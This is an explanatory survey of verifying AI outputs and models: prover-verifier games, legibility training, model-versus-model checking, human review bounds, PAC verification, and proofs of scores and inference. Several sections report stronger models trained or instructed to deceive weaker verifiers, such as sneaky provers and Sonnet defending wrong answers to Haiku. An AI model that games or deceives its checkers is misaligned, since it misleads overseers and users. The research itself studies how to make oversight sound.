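A prover that goes first does best by sending no information at all. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", and the verifier responds with accurate probabilities, which average 50%. If the messages let the verifier sort the questions into two equal groups, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the prover's average reward is

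$$\tfrac12(\ln 0.9+\ln 0.1)=\ln 0.3,$$

which is less than the ln 0.5 it gets from uninformative messages. And if the verifier already knows the question when it chooses a strategy, the best strategy is simply to output that question's answer.

In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, a verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected at least about 99% of false claims, while one trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them. The researchers note that their search may have missed some false proofs.

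### Why training may miss the equilibrium

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game to several rounds of messages. Let e₁ be the verifier's highest error probability on any true claim and e₀ its highest on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise e₁ + e₀, and the prover tries to minimise e₁ − e₀. A proof system, or pair of strategies, is valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. If a task has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day also show that the corresponding result for the single-message game can fail without that game's restrictions on the players' strategies.

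The theorem describes the equilibrium, but training may not reach it, for two reasons. First, e₁ and e₀ are worst cases over all inputs, while training normally minimises the average error on a finite sample. Second, training the verifier has to account for how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier's strategy. Calculating this response exactly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, so for a billion parameters the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Methods that need less computation may not converge, or may find only a local equilibrium.

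Hammond and Adam-Day tested the idea on Python programs, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. With several rounds of questions, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. They also ran each test case ten times and measured the share of cases in which the verifier was wrong every time, which most protocols reduced considerably. They warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and point out that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

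### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used the game to train models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to school mathematics problems that people could check more easily. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Human judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, and OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

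The team then trained the prover and a much smaller verifier in alternating rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier provers.
2. The prover gets an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns its reward with correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one with incorrect solutions that do so.

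Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The team calls this gap the *legibility tax*. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although the team says this part of the study had design flaws.

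The verifiers became harder to fool, especially the larger ones. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for the 8,000 training steps allowed. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three attacks still succeeded until the fourth round. One of these attacks rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Kirchner and colleagues required soundness only against provers of the same model family, and acknowledge that they had no simple way to test even that.

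They suggested separating the two goals by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this with a "translator" model that rewrites a fixed solver's solutions to make them easier to check. The rewritten solutions were easier to follow and no less accurate, but the paper leaves studies with human judges to future work.

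### Language models that question each other

Two models can also question each other without special training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim. The system reported an answer only if the second model accepted it and the first model had never changed its answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which the system reports an answer.

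The study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many fields at expert level.

| Benchmark | Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted answers | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
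| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA, acceptance by a smaller model was a useful sign that an answer was right. On HLE, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

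A simpler method did better for Sonnet on GPQA. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system reported only unanimous answers, coverage was 72% and accuracy 91.5%. This took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to their system, and they assume that the prover defends what it believes to be the best answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a later test in which Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong option on all 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6%), and 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The test covered only two particular ways of deceiving Haiku, so it can't establish soundness, which has to hold against every way.

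### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

The error of a sound test quickly becomes negligible with repetition, but the error of a fallible check may not. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of false claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false claim passes ten rounds is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the reviewer misses these claims because of a gap in knowledge, the same claims pass every time and the chance is still 20%.

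Many real cases probably lie in between. Let b be the share of false claims that fall into a blind spot and always pass, and let each of the others pass a round independently with probability s. A false claim then passes k rounds with probability

$$b+(1-b)\,s^k .$$

When b is 10% and s is 1/9, one round misses 20%, and even a thousand rounds miss 10%. A test with one round per claim gives a miss rate of 20% in all three cases, so a developer has to check the same claims repeatedly to tell the cases apart.

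Adding a different kind of check can help. On GPQA, 12 of Sonnet's unanimous answers were wrong, as were 13 of the answers Haiku accepted. Both methods approved 107 answers and were wrong on four of these, presumably the same four. Each method therefore caught about two-thirds of the other's errors, but four shared errors is more than the 12 × 13/198, or about 0.8, expected if the errors were independent. Some of this extra overlap is unsurprising, since Sonnet produced the answers in both cases and some questions are harder than others.

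### Separate bounds for a human reviewer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows how a person's checks could support a guarantee without assuming that rounds are independent. It uses three numbers for each check:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate response.

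If the person's mistakes always let the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. One failed check sets the value to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts once the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, so its value can't rise on average. Because the value starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ and the reviewer accepts the false claim is at most δ. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance after K checks is at least the product of all K values of a and c.

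The rounds can depend on one another, but q and c must hold after every possible dialogue, including one that a dishonest model has designed to confuse the reviewer. If the reviewer can't recognise a flaw, c is zero and q̄ is 1 for checks that depend on recognising it, so passing them adds no evidence. An average success rate across people or tasks doesn't establish c.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as not giving a speaker two sessions at once. Each time, the organiser checks one requirement, chosen at random. If the schedule violates exactly one, the check will miss it 99% of the time, even if the organiser makes no mistake.

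| Organiser does each check correctly | Checks needed for δ = 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 332 | practically zero |
| 99.9% of the time | 299 | 74% |

The last column assumes that the model always responds adequately and that a check done incorrectly may reject a good schedule. Adding checks gives more protection against bad schedules but also makes a good schedule more likely to be rejected.

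Small checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. The paper compares multiplying two matrices by hand with running Freivalds's test five times. If a person multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. If the same person performs each run of the test correctly about 99.1% of the time, that limit falls to 3.3% after five runs. A correct product then passes with probability at least 91%, allowing for a 1% chance of an inadequate response in each round.

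These reliability figures are assumptions, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether people can perform such checks reliably. In a related 2020 study that the paper cites, each judge saw a single step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In another, from 2024, explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincing errors.

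### Drawing answers until one passes

A user can also generate many answers and keep one that passes the check. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker is perfect, the chance of finding a correct answer in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k \approx 1-e^{-pk}$$

for small p. This approaches 1 as k grows. A model that is right only 1% of the time succeeds within 300 attempts with a probability of about 95%.

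With a fallible checker, let t be the share of correct answers it accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. On each attempt, it accepts a correct answer with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. If the user keeps the first accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f} .$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that the accepted answer is right. With p at 10%, t at 90% and f at 5%, the ceiling is 0.09/0.135, or two-thirds.

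| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker: correct answer | Fallible checker: correct answer | Fallible checker: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 67% | 33% |

If p falls to 1%, the ceiling falls to 15%, so resampling is least reliable on hard questions, where users need it most.

Drawing again can also remove the benefit of abstaining. Suppose a model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half, with the same t and f. With one attempt per question, the system reports an answer to 47.5% of the questions, and 95% of these answers are correct. If it tries again after every rejection, and the checker's errors vary from one attempt to the next, it eventually reports an answer to every question, and only half are correct. Sedoc and colleagues suggest studying a version of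 their system that restarts until it accepts, but note that acceptance would then overstate the system's confidence.

In the records that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct answers on GPQA and 15% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if Sonnet were right on only 10% of a harder set of questions, the ceiling on accuracy after checking would be 33%. On HLE, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Because it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, the ceiling is lower than Sonnet's accuracy without checking, and a user would do better to take the first answer unchecked.

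The rate f can also rise if training rewards a model for convincing the checker, as it did for the prover whose accuracy fell below 20% in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

### Tasks that a checker can't settle

A fallible checker can be improved only if the task has a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides tasks by what determines the answer.

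| Type of task | What determines the answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | The input alone | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | The input and further information that exists somewhere | Factual questions, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | Partly taste or opinion, with no fixed value | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Majumdar measures the difference with the *reliability ceiling*, I(X;Y)/H(Y). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y in bits, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the input X removes. If Y is a person's birthday and all 365 days are equally likely, H(Y) is about 8.5 bits. A name that gives no clue to the birthday removes none of this uncertainty, so the ceiling is zero. Adding the month of birth removes about 3.6 bits and raises the ceiling to 42%, and a birth record raises it to 100%. For an unverifiable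 task, no additional information raises the ceiling to 100%.

An answer can be fully verifiable and still hard to check. A map determines the length of the shortest delivery route, but verifying that a proposed route is the shortest can take enormous effort. Which category a task falls into also depends on how someone defines it. For example, whether a contract clause is fair may be a matter of opinion, but the question can have a definite answer if it is narrowed to whether a particular lawyer would call the clause fair.

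Majumdar also proves that regular checks slow the build-up of errors in a long output, assuming an oracle that finds and corrects each deviation. Such an oracle is plausible for code, where many errors show up in nearby syntax or types, but much less so for a poem, where a word may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet. For harmful content, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside the model can catch all harmful outputs in every case.

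## Verifying the accuracy of a whole model

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with a claimed accuracy of 80%. The buyer wants to verify the model's average accuracy, not a single answer. If the claim were 95% instead, the buyer could test the model on about 1,800 random questions and estimate its accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. But the tests are expensive if an expert has to judge each answer, and they don't show whether 95% is a good result, since another model of the same kind might reach 99%.

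### PAC verification

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced a proof system for the claim that a model is close to the best of its kind. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let D be a distribution over inputs with their labels, 0 or 1, and let H be the *hypothesis class*, the set of functions that the seller could have chosen from. The *loss* L_D(h) is the error rate of a function h, and L_D(H) is the lowest error rate in the class. The seller is the prover, and the buyer is the verifier, who ends by outputting some h or "reject". H is *α-PAC verifiable* if there are an efficient verifier and an efficient honest prover such that, for every D and all ε, δ > 0,

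$$\begin{aligned}\text{with the honest prover:}&\quad \Pr\big(h\ne\text{reject and } L_D(h)\le \alpha L_D(H)+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta,\\ \text{with any prover:}&\quad \Pr\big(h=\text{reject or } L_D(h)\le \alpha L_D(H)+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .\end{aligned}$$

The buyer can estimate L_D(h) by testing h. Showing that L_D(H), the lowest loss in the class, isn't much lower is harder because the buyer must rule out that any function in the class does much better, just as proving that a route is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. If the buyer already knows that some function in the class is perfect, L_D(H) is zero and the buyer only has to test h. About 1/ε² tests are then enough, no matter how much data the seller needed.

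Otherwise the seller can send a *certificate of loss*. Suppose a lender predicts that applicants will repay if their income is above some cut-off. In the data, 10% of applicants earn less than 30,000 and repay, and another 10% earn more than 50,000 and default. A cut-off below 30,000 is wrong about everyone in the second group, and any other cut-off is wrong about everyone in the first. Every cut-off therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and the buyer only has to check the two shares. In general, these certificates can prove only half of the true lowest error rate, so α is 2.

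Suppose the lender has a separate cut-off for each of d regions. The certificate lists two shares for each region, but the buyer doesn't have to estimate them one by one. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though most dates are nobody's birthday. Coincidences like this start to appear after about √d examples, and the buyer can use them to test whether a distribution matches the claimed one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the following sample sizes, given here without constant factors.

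| Task for d cut-offs | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Learning a model within ε of the best | at least (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Learning one within twice the lowest error plus ε, for ε up to 1/32 | at least d/log d |
| Verifying one within twice the lowest error plus ε | √d · log d · log(1/δ)/ε⁶ |
| Honest prover's data for that proof | about d³/ε⁴, times logarithmic factors |

The ε⁶ makes this result impractical. With ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, verifying takes fewer examples than learning the best model only when d is in the tens of billions. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) improves on this for a similar class, functions that are 1 on a union of d intervals. Its verifier needs about √d · log(1/δ)/ε^2.5 examples, with α = 1. When d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, √d/ε^2.5 is about 32,000, while d/ε² is a million. The prover sends a table showing how the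 data are distributed over about d/ε small intervals. The verifier tests the table using coincidences, then uses it to find a nearly optimal union of intervals.

### Limits on the saving

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that no class allows much more than this. In general, d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For every class, a verifier with α = 1 needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples. This is because the labels of d such inputs could be either pure coin tosses, so that every function has an error rate of 50%, or slightly biased towards a hidden pattern, so that the best function has an error rate of 50% − ε. A dishonest seller can claim that the labels are coin tosses when they aren't, and the verifier can't detect the bias with fewer examples.

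For some classes of functions, verification needs fewer examples than learning by at most a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about d² possible inputs, in which every function labels exactly half of the inputs 1. Suppose the correct label is always 1. Every function is then wrong on half of the inputs, and the best one is wrong on the rarest half. The verifier has to find out which inputs are rare, and it can't do so until inputs start to repeat, which takes about √(d²) = d examples, roughly as many as learning takes.

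Some learning methods need labels for inputs they choose, for instance from particular experiments. With a prover's help, a verifier can manage with random examples, which are easier to get. In a protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier asks the prover for the chosen labels and hides among the requests some inputs whose labels it already knows from random examples. A prover that lies often will probably be caught. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to functions approximately determined by k of their n input bits. The verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ random examples, however large n is. For example, if five genes out of 10,000 matter, 2ᵏ is 32.

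Gur and colleagues also show that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. This is consistent with the √d bound because they assume that each input has one fixed label, whereas the bound relies on labels that vary at random. They regard this case as trivial, since no real seller has unlimited computing power.

### One certificate for many buyers

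An interactive proof requires the seller to answer each buyer's questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives a method that lets the seller instead publish a single certificate that every buyer can check against their own data. The method applies to algorithms that learn by computing a series of averages over the data, such as gradient descent, which uses them to find the direction in which the average error falls fastest.

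Suppose an algorithm needs k averages with precision τ, and each request depends on earlier answers. The seller needs about √k/τ² examples, because reusing data for later requests risks overfitting. The certificate is the list of answers. A buyer who reads it knows every request before drawing any data, so about log(k)/τ² examples are enough to check all the answers. For 10,000 averages between 0 and 1 and a precision of 0.01, a standard bound shows that about 65,000 examples are enough for the buyer's check at 95% confidence.

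The certificate is valid for the buyer's distribution, even if the seller trained the model on different data. If the two distributions differ in a way that matters to the algorithm, the buyer will probably reject the certificate. The buyer saves data but not computing time, because checking the certificate means rerunning the whole algorithm. For a large language model, that would be far too expensive for most buyers.

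### Two competing sellers

A buyer choosing between two models may be able to use the rivalry between their sellers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) assumes two provers, at least one of them honest, and a referee who can consult the ground truth only rarely. In the paper's example, two models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction means making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

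The simplest version of the protocol works as follows:

1. The referee draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the correct answer and both models' answers for every input.
3. If the reports differ, the referee checks one disputed value and from then on relies on the prover who was right about it.
4. The referee picks the model with fewer errors in that prover's report.

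The referee needs at most one check. With a single prover and an error margin of one percentage point, a method by Goldwasser and colleagues would need on the order of 100 labelled examples and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The buyer has to keep the labelled examples secret from the prover.

Random inputs are inefficient for comparing very similar models. If the models disagree on one input in a million, nearly all random inputs are useless. Canetti and colleagues therefore devised a way for the referee to sample randomly from the inputs on which the models disagree and check that the provers haven't skewed the selection. On the order of 1 + 1/ε² of these samples are enough to bound the chosen model's error, except with a small probability. When all inputs are equally likely and answers are simply right or wrong, its error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. For other distributions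 and measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε. The referee still makes only one query. With a single prover, comparable precision would require the correct answer for almost every possible input.

The honest prover may need exponential time to find the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general if the provers can only query the models. Even if the provers can also read the models' code, polynomial time is not enough in general, assuming problems such as 3-SAT have no polynomial-time algorithm. The protocol identifies only the better of the two models, and both may be poor.

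### Proving a test score

With only one seller, the buyer can have the seller do most of the evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies claims that a model's average score is σ. The buyer should accept if the true score is within ε_c of σ and reject if it is more than ε_f away, each with probability at least 2/3. In between, either decision is allowed. The resources needed depend on the gap g = ε_f − ε_c.

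In the simplest protocol, the buyer draws random questions and sends them to the seller, who returns a verdict on the model's answer to each. The buyer checks that the average verdict is close to σ, then judges a few randomly chosen answers again. If σ is false, then except for a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative, either the average is too far from σ or more than a fraction g/4 of the verdicts are false.

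Suppose the seller claims 95% accuracy, with ε_c at one percentage point and ε_f at three, so the gap g is two points. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 2%, the formulas give about 106,000 evaluations for the seller and 920 for the buyer. A buyer working alone would need about 3,000. The saving is modest at this gap but grows as the gap narrows, because halving the gap doubles the buyer's evaluations with the seller's help and quadruples them without it.

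The buyer still has to collect all the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for scores away from 0% and 100%, the buyer needs at least on the order of 1/g² fresh questions, whatever the seller does. A dishonest seller can behave exactly as an honest one would if σ were true, so only the buyer's own sample can reveal the difference. The protocol is therefore useful mainly when judging an answer takes much more work than collecting a question.

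Generating the questions with software avoids this burden. The parties can fix the model and the generator, then use a public lottery to choose the questions. The seller evaluates them once, and any number of buyers can each check on the order of 1/g of the verdicts. But the certificate covers only generated questions. If the real and generated distributions differ by at most τ, an overall score also differs by at most τ, but the protocol doesn't measure τ. Scores for small groups are less reliable, because for a group that makes up 10% of the generated data, a τ of one percentage point can change the score by up to 22 points.

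### Judges who disagree

The seller's judges and the buyer's may disagree about whether an answer is correct or harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow the two sets of scores to differ arbitrarily on a share ρ of the questions and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

$$\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma .$$

The seller states the total score for the sample, then splits it into totals for two halves. The buyer picks one half at random, and the seller splits its total in the same way, until a single answer remains for the buyer to judge. They repeat this many times, and the buyer counts how often their score for the answer doesn't match the seller's. For scores between 0 and 1, a larger difference is more likely to count as a mismatch. The mismatch rate is at most about κ if the seller is honest and at least about g − κ if the claim is false. The buyer accepts if the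 rate is at most g/2, so the method works whenever g is greater than 2κ.

If the judges give opposite verdicts on 0.5% of answers and g is two points, the two rates are 0.5% and 1.5%. The buyer can tell them apart, but both sides need about four times as many evaluations as they would if the judges almost never disagreed. If the judges disagree on 1% of answers, both rates are 1%, and the protocol gives no guarantee. The protocol also certifies the score according to the seller's judges and assumes the limit on disagreement holds, so the buyer needs separate evidence that those judges are reasonable.

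### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onward, is the main statistical alternative. It turns a model's answers into sets that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, whatever the model's accuracy. It needs no prover and does not certify a score.

The buyer takes n questions with known answers and computes a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For a permitted error rate α, let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score. The set for a new question contains every answer whose score is at most q.

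The guarantee requires only that the n + 1 questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, if there are no ties. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, so

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Suppose nine questions have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. For α = 20%, k is 8 and q is 0.60. On a new question, the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 42% and 8%. Their scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92, so the set is A and B.

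The 80% is an average over questions and over the choice of the nine known ones. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, the sets could contain the correct answer for every easy question and for no hard one. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that this problem has no general solution for numerical predictions. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at every input, for every distribution, has to return infinitely wide ranges.

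For longer texts, a developer can split a model's output into separate claims and delete those whose confidence falls below a threshold. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in 2024 how to set the threshold so that all remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability. They achieved guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. Deleting a claim can leave later steps of an argument without support, so Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues required in 2025 that the remaining claims also follow from one another. They reached 90% on mathematical problems while keeping at least 80% of the claims. These rates, too, are averages over questions like those used to set the threshold.

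### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

A certified score applies only to the model that the buyer checked. The seller could later save money by answering with a smaller one. A *cryptographic proof of inference* prevents this. The seller first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, the seller sends a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced that answer from the user's question. The proof can keep the weights secret. Many such systems use sum-check for the matrix multiplications.

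Producing these proofs has taken a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A graphics processor can perform the run itself in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller.

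A proof of inference shows how the model computed an answer, not that the answer is true. Proofs about training have a similar limitation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a seller can prove that a training program ran correctly even if the training data were skewed or the program produced a poor model.

A buyer could combine the methods by verifying the 95% score and then requiring a proof of inference with every answer. The buyer would then know that each answer came from the tested model and that the model is wrong about 50 times in 1,000 on questions like those in the test. The buyer would still have to check each answer to find out which ones are wrong.
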